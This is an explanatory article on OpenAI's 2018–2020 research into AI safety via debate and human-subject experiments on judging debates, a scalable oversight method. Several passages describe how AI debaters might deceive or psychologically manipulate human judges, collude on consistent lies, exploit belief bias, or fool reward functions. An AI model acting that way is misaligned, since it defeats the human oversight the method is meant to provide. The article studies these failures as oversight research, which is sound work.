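# Debate and human-subject experiments on OpenAI's safety team, 2018 to 2019

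## The 2018 debate proposal and its first critics

Debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check unaided. Two systems argue for answers to the same question, a human judge picks the winner, and the training process rewards the winner. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei of OpenAI's safety team published the idea on 3 May 2018. Their paper, *AI safety via debate*, gave the rules of the game, an argument from complexity theory for expecting it to reach the truth, and a long list of ways it could fail. It also reported one small experiment on images of handwritten digits. Researchers now count debate among the methods of scalable oversight, which are ways of supervising AI systems on tasks too hard for people to check by themselves.

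### The supervision problem

Developers often have no formula for what they want from a machine learning system, so they rely on people to demonstrate it or to rate the system's attempts. For an easy task such as labelling photographs, people supply the right answers and the system imitates them. Other tasks are hard to demonstrate but easy to judge. A person may be unable to steer a simulated robot through a backflip but can watch its attempts and say which ones look right, and the system can learn from those judgments.

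Both approaches fail when a person cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the blog post that accompanied the paper, gave the examples of an agent working in computer security and an agent coordinating a large set of industrial robots. A developer could instead use something easier to measure, such as reported user satisfaction, but Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei warned in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018) that a system that learns to maximise it might keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

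One remedy is to have a second system point out flaws in the first system's answer. A person may recognise a flaw they would never have found themselves. But the criticism may also be wrong in a way the person cannot detect, in which case it needs to be criticised too, and so on. Irving and colleagues took debate to be the natural limit of this process, in which two agents keep answering each other until the remaining dispute is simple enough for a person to decide.

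### Amplification and the origins of the idea

Christiano had written about similar arrangements before. His *Advisor games* described a friendly adviser and an adversarial one who each propose a decision to a human judge, who does not know which is which. He also saw a defect in this arrangement, because the judge could settle on a trusted algorithm and use the advisers only to find out which of them had run it correctly, halving their disagreement until it concerned a single step of computation. The judge would still have to trust the algorithm, though not the advisers. In another essay, *Human arguments and AI control* on Arbital, he suggested rewarding whichever of two experts a layperson found more persuasive, and testing this with human experts in sessions of two to eight hours.

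The more direct ancestor is amplification, which trains a model to imitate a person who answers hard questions by splitting them into subquestions that the model answers. At first the model's answers are useless, so the person can answer only the questions they could answer alone. The model learns to copy those answers, which lets it help the person with slightly harder questions. It then learns those answers too, and the process repeats. Christiano and colleagues showed that this could work on five small algorithmic tasks, but a hand-written program did the splitting in place of a person, so the result gives no evidence on whether people can split up real problems.

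In the Future of Life Institute podcast *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving recalled how he got from amplification to debate. He had imagined training one module to explain a system's answers, another to explain those explanations, and so on, seemingly without end. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that mastered the board game Go, then suggested to him that machine learning was very good at two-player games with a winner and a loser. The series of modules would become a game of that kind if each new module had to find flaws in the previous one's output.

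### The rules and the central claim

The simplest version of the game has five rules:

1. Both debaters see the question.
2. Each debater states an answer, and the two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won.
5. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss, and each plays to maximise its chance of winning.

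The judge follows instructions in ordinary language, such as to pick whichever debater said the most useful true thing. The method does not require a debater to defend a falsehood, but experimenters usually assign one to do so to test whether lying helps a debater win. The debaters learn by self-play, improving by playing against themselves. Since human time is expensive, a second model can learn to predict the judge's verdicts and decide most of the training debates. After training, a debater trained to face strong opposition should open with an answer it can defend, so a user can take that answer without running a debate.

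The proposal depends on what Irving and colleagues called their central claim, that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treated this claim as empirical and thought it might hold for some questions and fail for others. Where it holds, they hoped that both debaters would tell the truth as convincingly as they could at any Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone.

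"AI Safety via Debate" illustrates the proposal with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge leans his way. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has no argument left that it expects to change the judge's mind.

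The four statements omit almost everything relevant, such as the beaches, the season and all the other possible destinations. The complete case for an answer is a tree containing every argument, every reply to it and every reply to that, and no judge could read it. But a strong opponent will attack the weakest place in the tree. If Alice opens with anything less than the best destination, Bob can name a better one and win. So when her answer survives the best attack Bob can find, the judge has evidence that the attacks he passed over would also fail. Similarly, someone who barely knows Go can watch a game between two professionals and form a fair idea of who is stronger, without being able to assess a single move.

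Debate needs strict rules to work. If one debater answers Alaska, the opponent answers Bali, and the first then switches to Hawaii, the first debater has admitted defeat, because Bali was evidently enough to beat Alaska. A debater also needs to refute only one of the opponent's points to win, even if the opponent made several. Competitive debates between people instead penalise speakers who leave a point unanswered, so Irving and colleagues expected that some judges would need explicit instruction on this rule.

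### The argument from complexity theory

To formalize the idea that a short debate can cover a huge tree, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a fast algorithm, H, and asked which yes-or-no questions a debate could settle. Here "fast" means that H's running time grows polynomially with the question's size, n, for example as n² or n³ rather than 2ⁿ.

A judge H who answers a question q alone can solve problems in the class P. If one debater can give the judge evidence x to check, the debater wins when some x makes H(q, x) true. This extends the judge's reach to NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify but may be hard to find. For example, finding the factors of a large number is hard, but multiplying them to check is easy. If an opponent can then respond, the first debater must find an x that makes H(q, x, y) true for every possible reply y, written ∃x ∀y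 H(q, x, y). Problems of this form make up Σ₂P, one level above NP. Each further round adds another "there exists" or "for all" and moves up another level. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes.

The paper proves that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a fast judge such that optimal play in a debate of polynomial length gives the right answer. The proof is two lines long because a standard textbook result already shows that every PSPACE problem can be written as a formula with alternating quantifiers.

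Suppose, for example, that the question is how many prime numbers there are up to 16. The correct answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice claims seven. She must say how many of the seven are in each half of the range, and Bob chooses which half to dispute. They then repeat the process with that half.

| Range in dispute | Alice's claim | How she splits it | True counts | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
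| 1–16 | 7 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 4 and 2 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 1 and 1 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 1 and 0 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 0 and 0 | 15 |

The judge now tests whether 15 is prime, finds that it is 3 × 5, and awards the debate to Bob. Alice could hide the extra prime anywhere, but her counts had to add up to a false total, so at least one of them was always false. If she had said six, every count could have been true, and Bob would have had no false one to challenge. The judge did a few additions and one primality test. A range of sixteen numbers takes four halvings, a million takes about twenty, and 2¹⁰⁰, far too many for anyone to check one by one, takes a hundred.

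The theorem makes the demanding assumptions that play is optimal, that the judge is limited but never errs, and that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Later work at OpenAI found serious problems when the debaters' computing power is limited. Irving and colleagues described the result as an analogy and did not expect practical systems to solve all of PSPACE. They concluded that, in principle, a weak judge need not limit the ability of the systems it supervises. How much of this applies to people is less clear. Bob can always locate the false half of a count because the parts add up to the total, but much human argument has no such structure.

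### Debate compared with amplification

PSPACE is the class of problems that adversarial games of polynomial length can decide, and equivalently the class that recursion of polynomial depth can decide. Debate corresponds to the games and amplification to the recursion, so in theory the two methods can solve about the same range of problems. In amplification, separate copies of the model with no stake in the outcome answer the subquestions, whereas in debate, players trained to defend a position give the answers. Christiano and colleagues considered this the largest conceptual difference between the methods.

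Unlike debate, amplification also requires a person to think of every subquestion that matters. Irving gave the example of a group assessing a job applicant whose name sounds black. Nobody in the group wants to be racist, but none of them thinks to ask whether the name is influencing them, so their answer is biased. A debater could raise the point for them, and they would only have to recognise it. Debate can also be much shorter. Finding the best vacation spot takes two steps if the judge can compare any two places, whereas the number of steps in amplification grows with the logarithm of the number of places.

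That advantage depends heavily on the strength of the debaters. In the interview with the Future of Life Institute, Irving imagined a debate about whether black swans exist in a world that contains exactly one. A debater who denies that they exist can challenge the opponent to show one, and will win if the opponent is too weak to find it.

### The worries in the paper

Irving and colleagues discussed ten reasons for concern. The most basic was that people might believe whatever they want to hear. Belief bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion. Irving and colleagues replied that the theorem implies some threshold of judging ability above which debate works, and that there are remedies if ordinary people fall below it: majority votes among several judges, selection of better judges, training, clearer instructions, or restricting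 debate to questions that people judge well. Their reply leaves the threshold unspecified. They also accepted that skilled debaters would learn to exploit belief bias, which helps the truth only if the bias is easier to reduce than to increase.

A second worry was that judges might not follow the argument. In one example, a proof runs to thousands of pages in a field of mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice says that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729, and Bob says that the lemma follows from earlier results. They narrow the dispute to one inference full of unfamiliar terms, and the judge checks only whether the conclusion follows from premises that both debaters accept. Alice cannot keep retreating by rejecting one premise after another, because she has already said where the *first* error is. Irving and colleagues expected this example to leave readers uneasy, and said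 that whether real people could judge this way was an empirical question. A debate might also run to a hundred statements when the judge can hold only three in mind at once. In theory that is still enough, but they suspected that people judging under this limit would make more mistakes.

Training a powerful system to be convincing also sounds alarming. Irving and colleagues found that the obvious fixes made things worse. If the judge rewarded both debaters for appearing honest, the game would no longer be zero-sum, and the two could collude on a consistent set of lies. They also pointed out that ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a system to maximise a reward, already produces systems that fool their reward functions. The comparison is fair, but it shows only that debate is not uniquely dangerous. To counter a debater that tries to manipulate the judge psychologically, they proposed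 keeping statements so short that an attack would take several, which would give the opponent time to expose it.

Some of the remaining worries concern training. Two debaters might learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies, and then lose to the first dishonest variant that appears. Systems trained to debate might also turn out weaker, or more expensive to train, than systems trained to answer directly, in which case developers might not use debate. Other worries concern the kinds of questions debate can handle. When a process involves chance, a dishonest debater can describe a sequence of events in which each step is plausible but the whole is very improbable, and the authors knew of no natural rule to prevent this. A debate may also fail to converge, with each new statement still swinging the judge to the other side at the end. An experimenter could easily detect this by asking for the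 judge's opinion during the debate.

### Reactions in May 2018

Three outside researchers commented in MIT Technology Review's *How can we be sure AI will behave?*, published the same day as the proposal. Vincent Conitzer of Duke University considered the work early but promising, and thought it could help AI systems explain their decisions. Iyad Rahwan of MIT warned that two systems might argue in circles and that nobody yet knew how to automate argument in natural language. Language models have since removed that second obstacle.

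Ariel Procaccia of Carnegie Mellon University found the idea interesting but suspected a contradiction in it. He said the agents may already need a solid grasp of human values to debate questions of value in terms a person can follow, so the approach was "arguably putting the cart before the horse". A partial answer is that a system can understand what people value without being disposed to act on it, and debate is supposed to supply the incentive. Irving later raised a closely related problem that seems harder to answer, and he regarded it as unresolved. Training on a large scale requires a model of the human judge, and if that model has to reach human level before the debaters can learn from it, someone must first align the model of the judge.

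The most detailed criticism came from Wei Dai, a cryptographer who had long written about AI risk, in the LessWrong discussion thread *AI Safety via Debate*. He liked the complexity analogy but noticed that the theorem lets statements grow with the size of the question, while the defence against manipulation needs every statement to be short. With short statements and few rounds, the game favours answers that are quick to defend. A debater writing software could easily show that its program was small and fast, but might never have room to justify the design. Irving replied that one could also call this a bias towards answers people can be confident of, and that what mattered was whether it produced misleading answers or merely less precise ones.

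Dai also objected that debate puts answers that rest on many weak pieces of evidence at a disadvantage. Someone who makes many claims with well-judged confidence will still be overconfident about a few of them by chance, and an opponent can look for those few and attack only them. Christiano was fairly optimistic about finding a fix. He was less optimistic when Dai asked how a debater could be sure of noticing a psychological attack and warning the judge in time. Christiano said that he was "not sold on debate as a defense" against such attacks, and that the paper's wording was a compromise among the authors, though not far from his own view.

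LessWrong also carried two review posts with nearly identical titles. In the more sceptical one, *Thoughts on AI safety via debate*, Gordon Worley (2018) objected to the rule against changing answers. If Bob's case for Bali makes Alice realise that Hawaii would be better still, she cannot switch to it, and Bali wins. Irving and colleagues had said they were interested in the equilibrium of training, where play would be optimal and Alice would have opened with Hawaii. The objection still applies to real players, who all fall short of optimal play.

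The other review was by the user Vaniver, who had played the game several times on a website that OpenAI set up for human players. He became more optimistic about debate but, as Shah noted in *The Alignment Newsletter #6* (2018), still worried that its success depended on the examples being simple. Two debaters may agree on every small fact about a drug but disagree about what those facts imply for patients. The judge then has nothing simple to look up and may need nearly as much expertise as the debaters.

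### A formal account of when truth wins

Eighteen months later, Kovařík and Carey (2019) tried to work out mathematically which debates favour the truth. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, they studied a simplified game that they called feature debate. A long list of features describes the world, and the question asks for a quantity that depends on them. In each of N rounds, each debater reveals the true value of one feature. The judge updates on the revealed values and forms an estimate, and the debater whose answer is closer to it wins.

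If the answer depends on at most N features, the debate reaches the correct answer, because either debater can reveal all of them without the other's cooperation. With even one more feature, there is no such guarantee, and the outcome can be as wrong as possible.

Kovařík and Carey constructed three kinds of question that debate handles badly. Some are unfair. To show that all ten parts of a machine are sound, the honest debater must reveal every one, while the opponent talks about something else until time runs out. Some are unstable. If the question is whether an odd number of switches are on, a single hidden switch can reverse the answer, so a judge who considers on and off equally likely stays at fifty-fifty until the last switch is revealed. A judge who expects most switches to be off will instead swing from one confident belief to the opposite one each time a debater reveals a switch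 that is on. Other questions allow stalling, where a debater raises an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely solution, and the honest side must spend a round on the solution. Alice's point about the passport has this form. A debater with enough such points can use up the judge's patience.

Debate works well on other questions. When the arguments are independent pieces of evidence, their strengths add up on the log-odds scale. Each debater should then present its strongest arguments, the order of speaking makes no difference, and the remaining error depends only on the evidence that neither side had time to present. When each feature is known to matter half as much as the one before, the error shrinks long before the debaters have covered every feature. After sixteen rounds it is at most a sixteenth of the answer's possible range. The analysis also yields a practical test, which is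 to swap who speaks first. If the result changes by much, the debate is probably not tracking the truth.

Players in feature debate can only reveal single facts, so they can't commit to subtotals as Alice did in the prime-counting game. Her commitments cut the dispute over the range up to 16 to four rounds. If players could only reveal whether individual numbers were prime, the guarantee for that range would need sixteen. Kovařík and Carey acknowledged this limitation, and thought that high-level claims to which a debater can be held were probably critical to debate's success. They also assumed an unusually good judge, who knows how likely each possible world is and updates on each new fact without error. They left judges with biased beliefs to future research.

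## The first experiments and the call for social scientists

### The MNIST experiment

Language models in 2018 were too weak to argue with each other, so Irving and colleagues first tested debate on images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The debaters saw the whole digit, while the judge saw only a few pixels that the debaters chose to reveal. The full image represented everything a powerful AI system might know and a person might not, and each pixel represented one statement in a debate.

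The judge was a small neural network. Irving and colleagues trained it to identify a digit from 6 random non-black pixels, or from 4 in a second version, and then left it unchanged. By itself, it was right 59.4% of the time with 6 pixels and 48.2% with 4. In the debate, one player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. Both announced their digits and then took turns revealing a non-black pixel until the judge had 6 or 4. They could choose misleading pixels but could not fake them. The player whose digit the judge scored higher won.

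A search program, not a trained model, chose each player's moves by running 10,000 trial continuations per move and checking how the judge would score the results. The liar played nine games on every image, one for each wrong digit, and won the image if any of the lies succeeded.

Even so, the honest player won on 88.9% of the test images with 6 pixels and 85.2% with 4, probably because an image usually contains better evidence for the truth than for a lie. In one game that Irving and colleagues described, the digit is a 5 and the liar calls it a 6. The liar reveals pixels along the bottom curve, which would fit a 6. The honest player responds by revealing pixels in the top right corner, where most sixes have none.

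Honesty did much worse without precommitment, the rule that a player must state a claim before the argument begins and may not change it later:

| Pixels | Who moves first | Honest wins without precommitment | Honest wins with precommitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Honest player | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | Liar | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | Average | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | Honest player | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | Liar | 81.5% | 90.4% |
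| 6 | Average | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Without precommitment, the judge chooses among all ten digits, and the liar wins if the judge picks any wrong one. If the digit is a 3 and the liar has committed to an 8, the liar has to convince the judge that it is an 8, and the honest player can use all three pixels to rule that out. Without that commitment, the liar can reveal pixels that fit several digits, see which of them the honest player rules out, and push the judge towards one that is left. The honest player then has to rule out nine digits with the same three pixels.

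Precommitment helps because the honest player can pick different pixels against each lie. Narrowing the judge's choice from ten digits to two doesn't explain the benefit, because the liar gets to try all nine lies and the honest player still has to beat every one. Alice's subtotals in the prime-counting game served the same purpose, since each limited what she could claim next.

The player who moved second had an advantage, because it could respond to the other player's last pixel. When the honest player moved first in the 4-pixel game without precommitment, it won 51.0% of the time, barely more than the judge's score on random pixels.

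Most of the successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspected that this was because they had banned players from revealing black pixels. The quickest way to show that a 5 is not an 8 is to reveal a black pixel where an 8 would have ink, but the honest player could only reveal pixels with ink.

For this judge, honesty was the best strategy on about nine images in ten, and on the rest a debater trained to win would learn to lie. The experiment cannot show how people would judge, because the network had no opinions for a debater to flatter and no arguments to follow. The players also had the unrealistic advantage of consulting the judge thousands of times about the image in dispute. Irving and colleagues allowed this to imitate debaters with nothing left to learn. A real debater would have to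 learn from limited experience what convinces people, and the experiment gives no evidence on whether training would produce good play.

### Cat or dog

OpenAI also opened a website where people could play all three roles. Only the debaters could see the photograph, which showed a cat or a dog. Players could upload their own image and flip a coin to decide who would lie, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's Debate Game teaches you and your friends how to lie* (2018). The debaters could say anything and draw rectangles, which the judge saw on a blank background. Each debater could reveal one pixel per game, and those pixels were the only evidence the judge could trust.

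This is less restrictive than it sounds. If Alice lies about the colour of a pixel, Bob can reveal that pixel and win. If he leaves it hidden, the judge can infer that she told the truth. Suppose Alice honestly says that the picture shows a cat and that a small rectangle contains its green eye. Bob says the picture shows a dog playing in grass and the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that a blade would continue to the top or bottom of the rectangle, where there is no green. Bob must now make up another explanation, and each one gives Alice more to attack, until the two disagree about a single pixel and she reveals it.

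When people at OpenAI played informally, the honest player usually won. However, people are slow at making up details. If a judge gave each player fifteen seconds to name as many details of the picture as possible, the honest player could read them off while the liar struggled. The players usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to give the liar a fair chance. An AI system might lie as fluently as it told the truth, so the honest player's success may have been due to the limits of human liars rather than to debate itself. Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, gave this as a reason to design the experiment more carefully before running it at full scale.

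### People in place of machines

Irving and Askell published their essay in the online journal Distill on 19 February 2019. They argued that debate can only be as good as its human judges, and that nobody knew how good those judges were. Experiments with machine judges, simple video games or grid puzzles could not settle this, because the problems might appear only when people argued in ordinary language about questions of value. No AI system could yet hold such an argument, so they proposed that people play the debaters as well as the judge.

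The idea resembles the "Wizard of Oz" method in human-computer interaction research, in which a person stands in for a machine, except that here the participants would know about the substitution. Such an experiment involves no machine learning. It requires skill in running studies of human reasoning, which few AI safety researchers had.

Irving and Askell wanted each experiment to test whether the *winning* strategy is honest for a given task and judge. Most people have had little practice at elaborate lying, so it is not enough for honest players to beat whatever opponents they are given. The experimenters must first let debaters practise and select the ones who win, and only then measure the judges. Even then, a better way to lie may exist that none of the debaters found.

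For this reason, their main worry was that experiments would show debate working when it does not. They thought negative results would be easier to trust, because if ordinary people can mislead a judge, a more capable system presumably can too. A judge who resists human liars may still be misled by such a system.

#### Debate as an amplifier

Irving and Askell described debate as an amplifier of whatever strengths or weaknesses the judge brings. A judge who can follow arguments they would never have thought of, check facts they would not have known to look up, and correct a bias once someone points it out would give better answers with debate than without it. If the judge instead welcomes anything that confirms a prejudice, debaters would be rewarded for supplying it, and the answers would get worse. They suggested there might be a threshold of ability that a judge must reach for debate to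 help rather than harm.

Askell had called this the "positive amplification threshold" in a 2018 talk at EA Global London, and described it as speculative. The 2018 paper inferred a threshold from the complexity theorem, but the essay presented it as an intuition that might be wrong. There could be a wide middle range in which debate is neither reliable nor harmful, or the threshold could vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall below it on many of them.

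Irving and Askell hoped that, if judging ability varies, they could find or train "superjudges". They were following the example of the Good Judgment Project, in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that some amateurs predicted world events much better than their peers and many professionals. These "superforecasters" stayed accurate for years and did even better in teams. Brief training in probability also made forecasters in general more accurate, even a year or two later.

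The comparison with forecasting has two weaknesses. The first is that forecasts can eventually be checked against events, but debate is meant for questions with no such check. Irving and Askell accepted this and proposed to begin with questions whose answers the experimenters know. The second is that a debater in training would search for whatever this particular judge gets wrong, and a forecaster has no such opponent. Skill at forecasting may therefore be weak evidence that someone can resist such a debater.

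A judge's success on questions with known answers is therefore a reason to trust them on other questions only if judging ability carries over from one subject to another. Irving and Askell also asked how well untrained people judge, whether practice or instruction improves them, and whether one can identify good judges without knowing the right answers. They wanted to know which topics people judge well, and whether rules for the debates, such as requiring a calm, factual style, would help. They were cautious about using teams of judges. A majority vote makes a group much more reliable than its members if each is right slightly more than half the time, but less reliable if each is right slightly less than half the time.

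### Choosing a task

Irving and Askell listed nine things they wanted from an experimental task, and many of them conflict.

The experimenters must know the right answer to the task so they can score the result, but a wrong answer must also sound plausible to the judge, or the honest debater will win too easily. The judge needs some facts to check, since nobody can usefully debate the result of a hidden coin flip. But a complete proof must be too long to fit into the debate, or one debater could just write it out. Psychologists have documented many biases in choices between gambles, but these choices may be unsuitable tasks because a short calculation can settle which gamble is better.

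Debaters must know more than the judge, and ideally they would argue about realistic questions in fields such as science or ethics. Such debates need experts, who are scarce and expensive, and a study needs many debates to reach statistical significance. Irving and Askell suggested counting knowledge of hobbies, local customs or football as expertise. But experts are also used to telling the truth about their subject, and outside law, politics and philosophy, few have practised building a consistent false account.

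Testing whether debate reduces prejudice requires a subject on which people are prejudiced, but people often disagree about the right answers on such subjects. Irving and Askell saw a partial solution in a well-known hiring study in which researchers sent about 5,000 résumés to employers and found that the chance of a reply depended on whether the applicant's name sounded white or African American. Experimenters would not need to know who deserves an interview, only that the name should make no difference. They could then test whether judges stop favouring one name after a debater points out the bias. The comparison with the original study would be imperfect because those employers did not know they were being studied.

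Finally, human liars may give themselves away by their voice, eyes or hesitation. Judges who read a finished transcript miss most of these signs, but they also cannot ask questions.

The cat-or-dog game does well on this list. Pictures are in endless supply, the debaters know the answer, and a judge who has seen one or two pixels will find almost anything plausible. But the judge can easily force a lying debater to reveal the lie, the game is unrealistic, and it has no obvious connection to prejudice.

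### Two debates between experts

For a more realistic test, people at OpenAI, including Christiano, held a few informal debates about theoretical computer science in front of laypeople. Two of these debates show how much the format mattered.

In one debate, the question was whether two complexity classes, P and BPP, are probably equal. BPP is like P except that its fast algorithms may make random choices and occasionally give a wrong answer. The debaters could point to short pieces of a definition on Wikipedia but not to any page that answered the question. To keep the liar from giving himself away, they wrote most of the transcript with little input from the layperson in the room, and then showed it to several others. The layperson in the room misunderstood the question and picked the liar. The honest debater could easily have corrected the mistake but never learned of it.

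In the next debate, the judge could comment and ask questions throughout. Each debater could quote one true sentence from Wikipedia, and everything else they said could be false. The question was how fast a quantum computer could solve Boolean satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes the formula true. The honest debater said the time probably grows exponentially with the number of variables. The liar said it grows only with the square of that number, so 100 variables would need about 10,000 operations. He credited this to Shor's algorithm, which actually factors large numbers.

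The liar described a procedure in which the computer's state moves a little closer to the solution at each step. The honest debater kept asking for the exact rule. In quantum mechanics, every possible state has a number called an amplitude, and the squares of the amplitudes are probabilities, which must add up to one. The liar's rule took an amount from one amplitude and added it to another, which generally changes that total. For example, amplitudes of 0.6 and 0.8 are allowed because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, but moving 0.1 from the second to the first gives 0.7 and 0.7, whose squares add up to 0.98. The liar replied that the machine corrects the total by a measurement after each step. The honest debater answered that the laws of physics must also hold before the measurement, and the debate then reached its 3,000-word limit.

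The judge said midway that a lot of the argument was "over my head", but still identified the honest debater, and so did everyone who later read the transcript.

Irving and Askell did not intend the transcript as data. The question has no proven answer, so the "truth" was what both debaters believed. The topic changed along with the format, so it is unclear whether the judge's questions made the difference. The liar also resisted several requests to write down his rule, and a reader could distrust him for that without understanding any physics. A more practised liar might have prepared one. Askell said in her talk that people seemed to update in the right direction, but that there was too little data to be sure.

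### Early experiments on amplification

Amplification relies on a person to split hard questions into easier ones, so it raised a similar doubt about people. Christiano and colleagues tested it on algorithmic tasks, but a program, rather than people, provided the examples of how to split a question. Their models learned almost as fast as models given the correct answers, and they needed only tens of thousands of these examples, compared with tens of millions of correct answers for ordinary training.

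Ought, a non-profit research organisation, had people do the splitting in a project called Factored Cognition. By July 2018 it had run only informal tests with single users. Ought (2018) reported seven one-hour sessions late that year, in which 7 to 10 people, some from OpenAI, answered reading questions from the American college entrance exam. Each participant saw only a small part of the work, usually for 90 seconds. Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took the group at least one to two hours, so they finished only a few. In a separate experiment, people took ten-minute turns on programming puzzles and passed on their notes. They made 281 attempts on 40 puzzles and solved 4. Some participants could not have solved the puzzles alone, so splitting up the work may not have caused the failures.

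In March 2019 Ought switched from producing answers to checking them, which brought its work close to debate. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes a set-up in which a judge who may read at most 650 characters chooses between two answers about a music review, one from an honest expert and the other from a malicious expert. The judge can ask up to six questions, and each pair of replies goes to a new judge, who faces the same choice. One such tree of questions ran for more than two months and involved 22 people without reaching an answer. Ought acknowledged that it had not yet shown that the method works reliably.

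A simpler version gave more definite results. Ought (2020) had experts write 24 true and 25 false claims about 49 film reviews and support them with quotations, while other experts chose quotations to rebut them. Different judges then assessed each step separately. Accuracy was 55% when judges saw only the claim, 65% when they also saw quotations, and 69% when intermediate claims linked the quotations to the claim. But Ought chose the scoring rule for each condition after seeing the data, and other choices lowered the 69% figure to 55%. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step.

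Some of the errors resemble the false eights in the MNIST game, where the honest player could not point to missing ink. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "rich kids" and "brats", but the reviewer meant that they were immature adults. No short quotation could show this, and the rules did not allow an explanation in the rebuttal. Ought proposed to allow explanations in future, but later turned to forecasting and to Elicit, an AI research assistant.

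### The response from social scientists

OpenAI had begun looking for collaborators before the essay appeared. Several of its researchers helped to organise a workshop at Stanford University's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences, led by Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Margaret Levi and Federica Carugati, and the group continued to meet regularly. OpenAI's *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), the announcement that accompanied the essay, invited social scientists to apply for full-time research posts. Irving and Askell expected the work to become large, and could not rule out that aligning a very capable system would take tens of thousands of people and tens of millions of short interactions, with many researchers to train the judges and check their work.

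The title became a slogan, and some readers took it to mean there were more jobs than there were. A computational cognitive scientist who had spent several years trying to enter the field later objected that the essay described a narrow role, suited to people with a doctorate, experience with large human-subject experiments and the ability to program. There were perhaps two openings a year at most, and an anthropologist or economist who could not program had little chance of being hired. Others replied that AI policy did need sociologists and economists, though that work is different from testing whether people can judge a debate.

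## Human debates at OpenAI in 2019 and 2020

In the second half of 2019, OpenAI began work on the research programme proposed in the essay. A team called Reflection-Humans, made up mainly of Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano, Long Ouyang and Geoffrey Irving, had people argue for right and wrong answers before a judge who knew less than they did. Whenever the dishonest debater found a way to win, the team changed the rules. It published the rules and the failures that led to them, but no controlled measurements of how often judges were right. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Barnes said that "experiments is a slightly strong word" for what she had been doing.

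### From crowd workers to physics puzzles

At first, two debaters took turns writing free-text statements of up to 350 characters. The team planned to show the transcripts to many workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and compare these judges' accuracy with two baselines. The easier baseline was judges' accuracy before reading anything, and the harder one was their accuracy after reading a single explanation, which might defend the right or the wrong answer.

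The team soon dropped this plan. It worried about data quality, since crowd workers try to finish as fast as possible, and it suspected that judges needed to ask questions. It brought in very able, motivated judges who could talk to the debaters, but these judges were still not reliably right, even after about an hour.

In theory, honest debaters should have a systematic advantage, but these debates gave no sign of one. The team therefore set a stricter target. Judges should pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, taking at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. The team mostly tested new rules on itself, because a small group could tell whether rules came anywhere near this target without a large statistical study.

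The team settled on puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics* for its questions. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble in it floats in water. When the cube melts, does the water level go down, stay the same or rise? It stays the same, because a floating object pushes aside its own weight of water, and the cube melts into almost exactly that weight. Puzzles like this need little mathematics, but they confuse most people and take several steps to explain. The team rejected a question about slinkies because videos showed what happens but none of the debaters could find a convincing explanation of why.

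The judges had to be attentive without knowing too much physics. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) described a screening test for judges from an online recruiting service. To pass, a candidate had to get all five critical-reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics question wrong.

### Evasion and structured rounds

An honest debater needs to steer the argument towards the flaw in the opponent's case, but in free-text debates this often failed. When the honest debater asked an awkward question, the liar would call it ambiguous, pretend to misunderstand it or ask something else. Many debates ended with both sides repeating the most persuasive part of their case. A liar who spoke first could also break the problem down in a misleading way and then fill in the parts with true statements, which left the honest side with little to deny.

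Barnes told Filan that a more careful reader would not have solved this. If two physicists accuse each other of a mistake in a field the judge doesn't understand, the judge cannot know which accusation to pursue. The debaters do know, so the new rules let them choose:

1. Both debaters give an answer at the same time, along with claims that support it.
2. Each debater reads the other's case and raises objections to it.
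3. Each debater concedes or contests the objections to their own case.
4. One contested objection becomes the whole subject of the next round.
5. When no contested objection remains, or the debate reaches a depth limit, the judge decides the last dispute, and whoever wins it wins the debate.

The judge also had to assume that at least one debater never lied. Anything both sides accepted therefore counted as true, and a debater lost if the judge caught them lying. The team argued that the assumption does no harm in the end, even when it is false, because if honesty beats every lie under this rule, the best strategy is to be honest. They were less sure about training, where both debaters might start out lying and neither would be reliably rewarded for lying somewhat less.

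A liar could stall by repeatedly raising the same pointless question, so debaters later had to give up a small part of their score to choose the next dispute. An honest debater who knows where the flaw is can do this several times, reach the flaw and win the points back, while a liar attacking a sound argument keeps losing points without finding a flaw.

Claims about probability needed a different fix. Suppose a statement has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the liar says 99.99%. If the win goes to whoever gave the actual outcome a higher probability, the liar wins 98 times in 100. The team instead scored debaters by the logarithm of the probability they gave the actual outcome. Over a hundred such claims, the liar would score about 2 points more than the honest debater on the 98 true ones, but about 11 points less on the two false ones.

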